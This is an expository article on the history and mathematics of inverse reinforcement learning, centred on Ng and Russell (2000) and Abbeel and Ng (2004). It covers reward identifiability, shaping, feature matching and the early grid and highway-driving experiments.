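# Inverse reinforcement learning at ICML: Ng and Russell (2000), Abbeel and Ng (2004) and the origins of value learning

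## The problem of inferring a reward, and the conference that took it up

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out, from a record of what a person or an animal does, what goal the behaviour serves. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer supplies a numerical reward and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. IRL reverses this by starting with the behaviour and inferring the reward. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the problem to machine learning in a 1998 conference abstract. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms for it, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used the idea to have a program learn a skill from an expert. Researchers in AI alignment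 have since drawn on this work for value learning, the effort to have a machine learn what people want instead of writing its goal down in advance.

### Driving as a decision problem

Both papers describe behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choices made step by step. An MDP for driving has a set of states, which describe where the car is, how fast it is moving and where the other cars are. In each state the driver can take actions such as braking, holding her speed or changing lanes. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, since the car behind may or may not make room. (The word "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.) A reward function gives each state, or each state and action together, a number for how good it is. The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1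 that multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. Abbeel and Ng add a distribution over starting states, and write MDP\R for an MDP without its reward function, which is the starting point for IRL.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. Its value is the total discounted reward that a driver who follows it can expect to collect:

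$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots \mid s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

Suppose the driver is stuck behind a slow truck. Following it is worth 1 per step. Pulling out through a tight gap is worth −2, once, and the open lane beyond is worth 2 for every step after that. With γ = 0.9, following the truck forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The open lane has a value of 20 once she reaches it, so pulling out now has a value of −2 + 0.9 × 20 = 16, and she should do it. With γ = 0.5, following has a value of 2 and pulling out has a value of 0, so a driver with the same likes and dislikes but less patience should stay behind the truck.

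For larger problems one cannot compare policies one at a time. The standard tool is an equation due to the mathematician Richard Bellman, by which the best value attainable from a state is the reward of the best action plus the discounted best value of whatever comes next:

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\right]$$

Behind the truck, with γ = 0.9, the driver compares 16 for pulling out now with 1 + 0.9 × 16 = 15.4 for waiting a step and then pulling out. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual ways of solving the equation, which are to start from any guess at V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, or to alternate between computing the value of a policy and improving the policy. Reinforcement learning can approximate the solution from experience without knowing the transition probabilities,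 but it still needs a reward.

Suppose an observer at the roadside sees the driver pull out, and knows that γ is 0.9 but not what her rewards are. Let *a* be her reward per step for following the truck, *b* her reward per step in the open lane, and *c* the penalty for pulling into the gap. If she drives in the way that maximizes her own rewards, he can conclude only that 9*b* − *c* is at least 10*a*. Infinitely many values of *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy that inequality, including all zeros. If he does not know γ either, he can infer even less, because a driver who stays behind the truck may hate changing lanes or may just care little about the next few minutes.

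*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines the general problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given an MDP without its reward function. Most of the difficulty is in defining "best", and much of the research since 2000 consists of competing definitions.

### What Russell wanted it for

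Russell (1998) posed the problem at the Conference on Computational Learning Theory (COLT) in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, one use he had in mind was building computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. His references include studies of foraging bees, of how birds learn song, and of horses changing gait. One of the two papers on horses concerns the energy a horse uses at each gait, and the other concerns a mechanical trigger for the switch from trot to gallop. A modeller who wants to state what a horse's choice of gait optimises therefore has at least two candidates, and needs a principled way to choose between them from how horses behave.

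Finding out what reward a natural system is optimising was still a motive two years later, when Ng and Russell named it in the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as one of two uses for IRL, alongside acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert. The hope was reasonable. Abbeel and Ng point to results in biomechanics in which a simple reward function accounts for complicated movement, such as a model in which primates move their limbs to minimise jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. Researchers had usually constructed such functions by hand, and IRL was meant to infer them from data.

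The other motive was practical. In chess the reward is obviously 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust contrast this with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody has a ready formula. Abbeel and Ng's example was highway driving. A driver wants to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, stay away from the curb and very far from pedestrians, hold a reasonable speed, perhaps favour the middle lane slightly, and not change lanes too often. To write her reward function, a designer must weight each of these goals correctly relative to the others. Abbeel and Ng remark that they both drive competently but could not confidently write the function down. They add in a footnote that the reward is easy enough to state in English, since a driver is perhaps maximising her "personal happiness", but a program needs that as a function of the states of the road.

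In practice, according to them and the engineers they had talked to, people adjusted the reward by hand until the machine behaved as they wanted. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car that has to merge onto a congested freeway. The designer might give +1 for an action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the car it must slot in behind, and −1 for the opposite. The car may still merge too close behind one vehicle or too close in front of another, so the designer has to add terms and tune again. Abbeel and Ng (2017) still open their encyclopedia entry, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with this complaint about hand-tuning. The remedy, inferring the reward from behaviour, is also still in use. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to infer travellers' route preferences, including how they trade distance against traffic, hills and scenery. The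 resulting reward function has 360 million parameters, too many to set by hand, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Arora and Doshi credit Russell's 1998 abstract with a reason to infer a reward instead of just copying the demonstrated actions, which is that a reward function transfers better than a policy. A small change in the environment, such as brakes that respond less reliably, can make a copied policy useless even though the driver still wants the same things from the trip. Ng and Russell stated this as a general principle in 2000, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The fuller quotation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) is more careful, presenting the claim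 as a presupposition on which reinforcement learning rests. Nobody had shown it to be true of people or bees. Transferability also helps only someone who has found the right reward function, since the roadside observer's three zeros would transfer to any road but would give a car no guidance.

Later writers differ on how much of this problem Russell saw at the start. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the observation to Russell's 1998 abstract.

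### Older versions of the question

Engineers and economists had already worked on this problem. Cao and colleagues trace it to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 asked whether one could observe an optimal controller and recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost function it minimises. In economics, Thomas Sargent published a dynamic version in 1978, working backwards from the demand for labour over time. From 1987, John Rust built models of people who make a series of choices and take the future into account. Two people in what looks like the same situation often choose differently, which a single optimal rule cannot produce, so Rust let each person respond to influences that the economist does not observe. To the economist, the better option is then more likely to be chosen, but not certain. IRL researchers later derived the same formula for these probabilities in a different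 way.

The economists wanted the reward itself because they needed to predict what people would do under a policy that no one had yet tried. As in Russell's argument about transfer, a summary of past behaviour is a poor guide to that. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily, and with so little variation, that there is almost no evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what Danish car owners want and computed how they would behave under other tax rates.

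Rawat and Rust (the same John Rust) say that the two fields had independent origins. That seems fair for the methods, though Russell knew of the economists' work, since his 1998 references include Sargent's article and a manuscript by Rust. Economists tend to study the inferred reward itself, whereas machine learning researchers, as Swamy and colleagues observe, more often use it to imitate or forecast the expert.

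### What appeared at ICML, and what did not

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is an annual meeting that publishes its papers in full. Its role in this history begins in 1999, when Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell presented a paper there on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning. They showed which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Ng and Russell presented their eight-page paper on inverse reinforcement learning at the seventeenth conference, held at Stanford from 29 June to 2 July 2000. Abbeel and Ng, by then both at Stanford, presented theirs at the 2004 meeting in Banff.

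Several successors also appeared at ICML. Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich presented *Maximum Margin Planning* in 2006. Umar Syed, Michael Bowling and Robert Schapire presented a linear-programming method for apprenticeship learning in 2008, and Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Abbeel presented a method that uses neural networks in 2016. In 2023, Swamy and colleagues addressed an inefficiency that dated from the early work. The usual algorithms guess a reward, solve a whole reinforcement learning problem to see what behaviour it produces, and then guess again. Swamy and colleagues start the learner from states that the expert visited, so it can skip most of the exploring.

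ICML published the founding algorithms, but the statement of the problem and the later work that matters most to alignment appeared elsewhere. Russell had posed the problem at COLT. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir presented Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward function, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2007. Maximum entropy IRL, a probabilistic method that became one of the most widely used, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2008. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot, appeared at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in 2016.

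Neither founding paper won the prize that ICML gives to an influential paper from the conference ten years before. For the 2000 conference, area chairs and board members voted on a shortlist of six papers (ICML, 2010). The clear winner was a paper by Erin Allwein, Schapire and Yoram Singer on reducing the task of sorting things into many classes to a set of two-way decisions. Schapire had also worked on apprenticeship learning by then. For the 2004 conference, ICML (2014) chose a paper by Francis Bach, Gert Lanckriet and Michael Jordan on multiple kernel learning, a way of combining several measures of similarity between examples. Neither choice is strong evidence that the founding papers lacked influence, since each prize went to only one paper and much of the interest in IRL from alignment researchers came later.

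By 2016 the literature contained three views of what a machine should learn from watching a person. Ng and Russell wanted it to recover the person's reward function. Abbeel and Ng wanted it to perform about as well as she does by her own standard, and accepted that it might never learn what that standard is. In CIRL, she is a partner who knows the goal and can teach it, and the machine has reason to learn because it shares her reward but doesn't know at first what it is.

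## Ng and Russell (2000): recovering the reward from behaviour

The case for learning the reward starts from the fact that a reward function can be very simple. Suppose a robot has to cross a floor of 25 squares to reach one corner. Its policy needs a direction for every square, but its reward function can be 1 in the corner and 0 everywhere else. If someone builds a wall across the floor, several of the directions become wrong, but the reward is still right. On this view, a machine that learns the reward has learned the task itself rather than one solution to it. A lecture at McGill University (2024) still starts from this view and credits IRL with advances in several areas of robotics.

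### The condition on the reward

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. In the simplest case there are finitely many states, and the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the whole policy. The reward R depends only on the state, so it can be written as a column of numbers, one per state. For each action *a*, P_a is a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that *a* leads from state *i* to state *j*. The names of the actions are arbitrary, so one can call the agent's choice in every state a₁.

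Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out the derivation. The value of the policy is the reward in the present state plus the discounted value of wherever a₁ leads, which one can solve for V:

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. Its entry in row *i*, column *j* is the expected discounted number of visits to state *j* if the agent starts in state *i*. Multiplying the inverse by R adds up the reward from those visits.

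By Bellman's equation, the policy is optimal exactly when no other action would do better in any state. The agent collects the reward of its present state whatever it does, so only the destinations matter, and the requirement is that P_a₁V be at least P_aV in every row, for every other action *a*. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a_1$$

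With N states and k actions, these are N(k − 1) linear inequalities in N unknowns, and the observer can check any proposed reward against them. The constraints are weak, because if R satisfies them, so does R multiplied by any positive number, or R with the same amount added in every state. Ng and Russell call this abundance of solutions degeneracy.

For example, in a world with two states, suppose a₁ always leads to state 2, a₂ always leads to state 1, and the agent always picks a₁. State 2 is worth R₂/(1 − γ), because the agent stays there forever, and state 1 is worth R₁ + γR₂/(1 − γ). The difference is R₂ − R₁, so the condition reduces, in both rows and for any γ, to R₂ ≥ R₁. The observer learns that the agent likes state 2 at least as much as state 1. Rewards of (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (50, 51) all satisfy this condition, and so does (0, 0), under which the agent doesn't care where it goes.

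### Choosing one reward with a linear program

To pick one reward from this set, Ng and Russell proposed two heuristics. The reward should make the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible, and it should be simple, with values near zero in most states. Together they give a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

$$\max_R \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{a \ne a_1} \left[(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i))(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R\right] - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} |R_i|$$

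P_a(i) is row *i* of P_a, so the bracket is the gap in value between the observed action and an alternative in state *i*. The minimum selects the next best action. The weight λ sets how heavily large rewards are penalised. The rewards must also satisfy the optimality condition and lie between −1 and 1, because without this bound the gaps could grow without limit.

In the two-state world the gap is R₂ − R₁ in each state, so the program maximises 2(R₂ − R₁) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|). Lowering R₁ below zero or raising R₂ above it by one unit adds 2 to the first term and λ to the penalty. The optimal reward (R₁, R₂) is therefore (−1, 1) when λ is below 2 and (0, 0) when it is above 2. At λ = 2, every reward with R₁ ≤ 0 ≤ R₂ ties. Ng and Russell described this kind of jump to zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that a critical value of λ always exists and give a formula for it, which yields 2 here. With more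 states, raising λ tends to make the reward zero in some states before others, so a value just below the critical one is a reasonable choice for getting a simple, nonzero reward.

Much of the answer (−1, 1) does not come from the agent's behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, explain the ambiguity with a nearly identical case: someone who moves from A to B may like B or may dislike A. The program's answer makes B good and A bad by equal amounts. The size of the numbers comes from the bound, which Zhu and colleagues tell users to set to any positive number. The preference for large gaps is also an assumption about the agent. Shehab and colleagues read it as maximising opportunity cost, the difference in value between the chosen action and the best alternative, but plenty of people choose between options they find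 nearly equal.

Newer versions have the same difficulty. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) applies linear programming to fixed records of demonstrations and to human feedback, and all-zero rewards remain feasible. To address this, it adds recordings of worse behaviour and maximises the gap between those and the expert's. Such recordings are a better basis for comparison than hypothetical alternatives, provided someone has them and knows that the behaviour is worse.

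### Large state spaces and recorded behaviour

When the state is continuous, such as a car's position and speed, there is no finite column R and there are infinitely many inequalities. Ng and Russell's second algorithm handles this by writing the reward as a weighted sum of fixed functions that the designer supplies:

$$R(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \alpha_j\, \phi_j(s)$$

The program has to find only the weights α. If V₁ is the policy's value when φ₁ is the entire reward, and V₂ through V_d are defined likewise, then the policy's value under the full reward is V = α₁V₁ + … + α_dV_d. The inequalities therefore stay linear in the weights, and the program checks them at a finite sample of states. The designer's functions may be too crude for any useful weights to satisfy every inequality, so the program allows violations but counts a shortfall twice as much as a surplus of the same size. *Inverse Reinforcement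 Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) later extended the exact condition to continuous states, using infinite matrices in place of finite ones.

The third algorithm is for the more realistic case in which the observer has only recorded trajectories, not the expert's policy. He also needs a simulator to run other policies. From the recordings he estimates how much of each φ the expert collects, discounted over time, and he does the same for a random policy in the simulator. He then looks for weights, each between −1 and 1, under which the expert scores higher than the random policy. He computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of policies the expert has to beat, and solves for new weights. He repeats this until he is satisfied. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, Parr (2024) judges the approach impractical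 but an important first step.

### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested the algorithms on small simulated problems in which they had set the reward themselves, so they could compare the recovered reward with the true one. Shaz-5 gives the settings in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, an independent reimplementation. The first problem is a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and tries to reach the upper right, where the episode ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moves at random. Given the policy, both the original program and the reimplementation produced a reward close to the true one.

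Ng and Russell tested their second algorithm on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top. The algorithm built its estimate of the reward from 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position, and the estimate had the right structure. In another version, the reward was near the bottom of the valley, and the algorithm again recovered most of its shape.

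The hill task also shows the limits of the rule that adding a constant to the reward makes no difference. Adding 2 to the reward for every step before the top means each step earns +1, so the best plan is to never reach the top. As *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes, such shifts are harmless only when the agent's actions cannot change how long the episode lasts.

Ng and Russell tested the third algorithm on a continuous version of the grid, a unit square in which each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus noise. The true reward was 1 in a small square at the upper right and 0 elsewhere. The best policy for the fitted reward differed from the true best policy in 3 to 10 per cent of cases, yet they detected no loss of value when they scored it by the true reward. This is possible because going up and going right are about equally good for most of the way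 to the corner, so a policy can differ from the expert's there without losing value.

These are favourable conditions. The demonstrations were optimal by construction, and the designers knew roughly what kind of reward they were looking for. More importantly, the learned reward was tested in the same environment it was learned in. The experiments therefore support the claim that IRL can reproduce good behaviour, but they give little evidence about whether a learned reward transfers to a new situation.

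Zhu and colleagues reran the experiment on a larger problem, a 16 by 16 grid, and got similar results. They solved the first linear program in 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean the same pattern, and a random reward would score around 0), and its best policy matched the expert's in 94 per cent of states. They recommend the method to psychologists and neuroscientists because it avoids a search that can get stuck at a local optimum. They also warn that it often returns all zeros when an animal pursues one subgoal after another, since no single fixed reward then makes all of its actions optimal. They fix this by cutting the recording into segments and fitting a reward to each.

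### Whether behaviour can determine a reward

Ng and Russell had already helped to show that the problem goes beyond zeros and constants. In their 1999 paper on reward shaping, written with Harada, they took any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole trajectory the additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

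What remains depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the best, whatever the transition probabilities. This helps someone designing a reward but makes it harder to infer one from behaviour.

In the two-state world with γ = 0.9, suppose Ada receives a reward of 1 for every step she spends in state 2. Ben receives nothing for staying there, but gets 9 for arriving and −9 for leaving. Their rewards differ by shaping, with Φ equal to 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. Starting from state 1, always choosing a₁ is worth 9 to both of them, and they rank all policies the same way. However long an observer watched them, their behaviour would not reveal that Ada is rewarded for being in state 2 and Ben only for getting there.

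One might hope to learn more from people who make mistakes. A perfectly rational agent reveals only which action is best, whereas someone who errs more often when the stakes are low also reveals how much better it is. The usual model of such a noisily rational person, which Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt as standard, is

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

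where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* now and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. For Ada, a₁ is better than a₂ by 0.9, so with β = 1 she picks it 71 per cent of the time. An observer who knows β, and knows that her reward depends only on the state, can work back from 71 per cent to R₂ − R₁ = 1. If he doesn't know β, he can't distinguish her from someone twice as reliable who cares half as much. And Ben, for whom the gap is also 0.9, picks a₁ 71 per cent of the time as well.

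Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, represents the remaining ambiguity with a probability distribution over rewards. In the two-state world, with β known and reward depending only on the state, more observations of Ada would concentrate the distribution on rewards with R₂ − R₁ = 1. They would not change the prior odds between (0, 1) and (−1, 0), that is, between Ada liking state 2 and disliking state 1. Although the distribution does not supply this missing information, it improves on false confidence in (−1, 1), because a machine that tracks its uncertainty can act cautiously or ask for a demonstration where it would help most.

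For years the method was also too slow for anything but small problems, mainly because it had to solve for the best policy again for each candidate reward. Bajgar and colleagues avoid this by learning a distribution over Q* and converting it to rewards in one step with Bellman's equation. Their method is the first Bayesian one demonstrated on tasks with raw pixel input, including two Atari games.

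How much ambiguity is left, even with unlimited data, is the question of identifiability. Cao and colleagues answered it exactly for a close relative of the noisily rational agent, one who takes her own future randomness into account. Given her policy π, one can choose any function *v* of the state, and there is exactly one reward for which π is optimal and *v* is the value function:

$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

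The terms in *v* are shaping terms again, with the sign reversed and averaged over next states. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so one unknown remains per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to much more general state and action spaces, where the data also don't determine the reward for actions the expert never takes.

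Cao and colleagues also showed that the policies of two agents with the same reward together determine that reward up to a constant if the agents have different discount factors or face sufficiently different transition probabilities. Ada and Ben's rewards, for example, could be told apart if both became impatient. With γ = 0.5, Ada would pick a₁ about 62 per cent of the time and Ben about 99 per cent, because his 9 arrives at once and her enjoyment is spread over the future. In practice, it is hard to find two people with the same wants and different patience. Watching one person in several environments is more feasible, though small errors in the data can lead to large errors in the inferred reward if the environments are too alike.

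A known deadline can also help identify the reward. On the last step only the immediate reward matters, and on earlier steps the future matters too, so the change in behaviour separates the two. According to Cao and colleagues, Kim and others proved in 2021 that this identifies the reward up to a constant in certain deterministic problems, if the reward does not change over time. Cao and colleagues extended the result to problems with chance. The reward cannot be identified this way if the world alternates strictly between two groups of states, because one can then add c to every reward in one group and subtract c/γ from every reward in the other without affecting any choice.

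Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and others, 2022) catalogues the changes to a reward that would go undetected in each source of data, and compares them with the changes that a given use can tolerate. Ben's reward predicts Ada's behaviour in her present world as well as her own reward does. But suppose the machine has stored Ben's reward by state and action, as 9 for taking a₁ in state 1, and someone changes the world so that a₁ leads to state 1 and a₂ to state 2. Ada would switch to a₂, but a machine with the stored reward would stay in state 1 and take a₁ forever, collecting 9 each time.

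This is a serious problem for the original argument, because the reward was supposed to do better than the policy when the environment changed. Lazzati and Metelli made the general point in 2025 that rewards that explain the same demonstrations can lead to different policies in a new setting, so one needs a further criterion to choose a policy. Ng and Russell's assumption that reward depends only on the state would exclude Ben and save the two-state example. But it is an assumption about people, and a driver may well dislike the act of changing lanes.

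Other researchers add different assumptions. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state, which supplies the n missing numbers. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) likewise uses a normalisation to pick one reward from the set of equivalent ones. Shehab and colleagues look for the reward that changes least often over time, or that needs the fewest features. These are sensible ways to get a definite answer, but the answer depends on the assumption, which the demonstrations often can't test. The source of the noise is also open to interpretation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that an agent who responds to influences the observer can't see produces the same data as one who is rewarded for varying her choices.

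The surviving position is narrower than the one Ng and Russell started from. Behaviour in a single environment does not determine a reward, but behaviour in several environments, or behaviour combined with a correct assumption about the reward's form, sometimes does. Some recent work no longer tries to recover the true reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), which infers the reward of a player who responds to another's strategy, instead looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same responses.

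## Abbeel and Ng (2004): matching the expert without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine that could drive as well as its teacher. The ambiguity of the reward matters less for that goal if the reward has a certain form.

### Feature expectations

As Ng and Russell did for large state spaces, Abbeel and Ng write the reward as a weighted sum of features that the designer supplies, R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of k numbers between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. They call the discounted amount of each feature that a policy is expected to accumulate its feature expectations:

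$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \mid \pi\right]$$

The weights are constants, so they come outside the expectation, and the value of a policy is w · μ(π). Suppose that the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| = |w \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)|$$
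$$\le \|w\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le 1 \cdot \varepsilon$$

The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The result depends on w only through its length, so it holds for any weights. It also doesn't require the expert to be optimal.

For example, suppose a driver chooses the right, middle or left lane at every step, and γ = 0.75, so that the discounted steps add up to 4. The two features are being in the right lane and being in the middle lane. The expert spends 3 discounted steps in the right lane and 1 in the middle, so μ_E = (3, 1). Another policy spends 1 in the right lane, 1 in the middle and 2 in the left, so its feature expectations are (1, 1), at a distance of 2 from the expert's. If the expert cares only about the right lane, the reward weights are (1, 0), and the policy earns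 1 while the expert earns 3.

### Finding a policy that matches

Like Ng and Russell's third algorithm, the method alternates between guessing weights and computing the best policy for them. It starts from an arbitrary policy. The max-margin version then repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
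2. If t is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights and add it to the list.

The limit on length makes step 1 a quadratic program, whereas Ng and Russell used a linear one. A support vector machine solves the same problem when it separates two classes of points by the widest gap. Here, one class is the expert and the other is the learner's policies.

When the loop stops, at least one policy on the list does as well as the expert, to within ε, whatever the true weights are, but which policy does so depends on the weights. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, and Abbeel and Ng show that she needs to look at no more than k + 1 of them. Alternatively, she can have the machine pick a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen to bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's. This single mixture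 then meets the guarantee whatever the true weights are.

The projection version needs no quadratic program. It keeps one running point, μ̄, the feature expectations of a mixture of policies, and uses μ_E − μ̄ as the reward weights. After computing the best policy for those weights, it draws a line from μ̄ to that policy's feature expectations and moves μ̄ to the point on the line nearest μ_E.

In the lane example, μ̄ starts at (1, 1), so the first weights are (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). They reward only the right lane, and the best policy never leaves it, which gives (4, 0). The line from (1, 1) to (4, 0) has direction (3, −1), and the point on it nearest the expert is

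$$\bar\mu = (1,1) + \frac{(3,-1)\cdot(2,0)}{(3,-1)\cdot(3,-1)}\,(3,-1) = (1,1) + 0.6\,(3,-1) = (2.8,\ 0.4)$$

The distance to the expert has fallen from 2 to √(0.2² + 0.6²), or about 0.63. The new point represents following the right-lane policy on 60 per cent of trips and the first policy on the rest. The next weights, (0.2, 0.6), favour the middle lane, where this mixture falls furthest short of the expert.

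The max-margin version would do the same up to this point. The best policy for the new weights never leaves the middle lane, giving (0, 4), and projecting again reduces the distance to 0.53. The max-margin version still has all three policies available and can match the expert exactly by staying in the right lane on three quarters of trips and in the middle lane on the others. But when Abbeel and Ng compared the two versions on a large grid, the versions converged at similar rates, with projection slightly faster.

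*Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) adapts this loop for a quantum computer and allows each new policy to be only nearly optimal.

### How many iterations and demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem is that both versions stop after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

iterations. The best policy for the current weights scores at least as high on them as the expert does. It therefore lies level with her or beyond her in the direction of the weights, and a line towards it passes closer to her than the current point. Until the distance falls below ε, each iteration shrinks it by at least a fixed factor.

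The second theorem deals with the fact that the learner has to estimate μ_E from a limited number of demonstrations. To come within ε of the expert's value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. The number of states does not appear, and neither does the complexity of the expert's policy. She may respond to traffic in intricate ways, but the learner only has to estimate k averages.

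With 15 features, γ = 0.99, ε = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3,000 × log 600, or about 19,000 demonstrations. The 15 features match Abbeel and Ng's driving test, but the other numbers are illustrative. They are also lenient, since a policy's value can range from −100 to 100 and a loss of 10 is substantial. The driving test used one two-minute demonstration, so the theorem can't explain its success. Part of the gap comes from the proof, which allows for the worst possible variation between demonstrations. A two-minute drive sampled ten times a second contains 1,200 observations, enough to estimate how often a driver uses each lane, but not how she handles something that happens once a month.

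*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) proves that for any method that imitates from features alone, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows as 1/ε². Here ε is the tolerated loss, so halving it requires four times as many demonstrations.

### The grid and the highway

The first experiments used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16. Each region had its own feature and, with probability 0.1, a positive reward. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time. Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with three ways of copying the expert's actions. The first repeated the expert's action in each square she had visited and moved at random in the others. The second chose each action as often as she had in that region, and the third always chose her most frequent action there.

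Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. The methods that copied the expert region by region never came close, because a single rule for all 256 squares in a region is too crude. Apprenticeship learning needed even fewer demonstrations when it was told in advance which regions had any reward. The comparison favours it in some ways. The reward was exactly a weighted sum of the features, and the learner knew the transition probabilities, which the copying methods could not use. The reported score was also that of the best policy the algorithm produced.

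In the second experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the others, and could not slow down, so the driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five features indicated which lane or side of the road the car was on, and ten indicated the distance to the nearest car in its lane. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations on each style. The table gives the share of time the expert and the learner spent in collision, and the collision weight in the reward that produced the learner's policy.

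| Style | Expert's collisions | Learner's collisions | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.2340 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty: drive off-road, return to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | 0.1079 |
| Middle lane: ignore other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.0094 |

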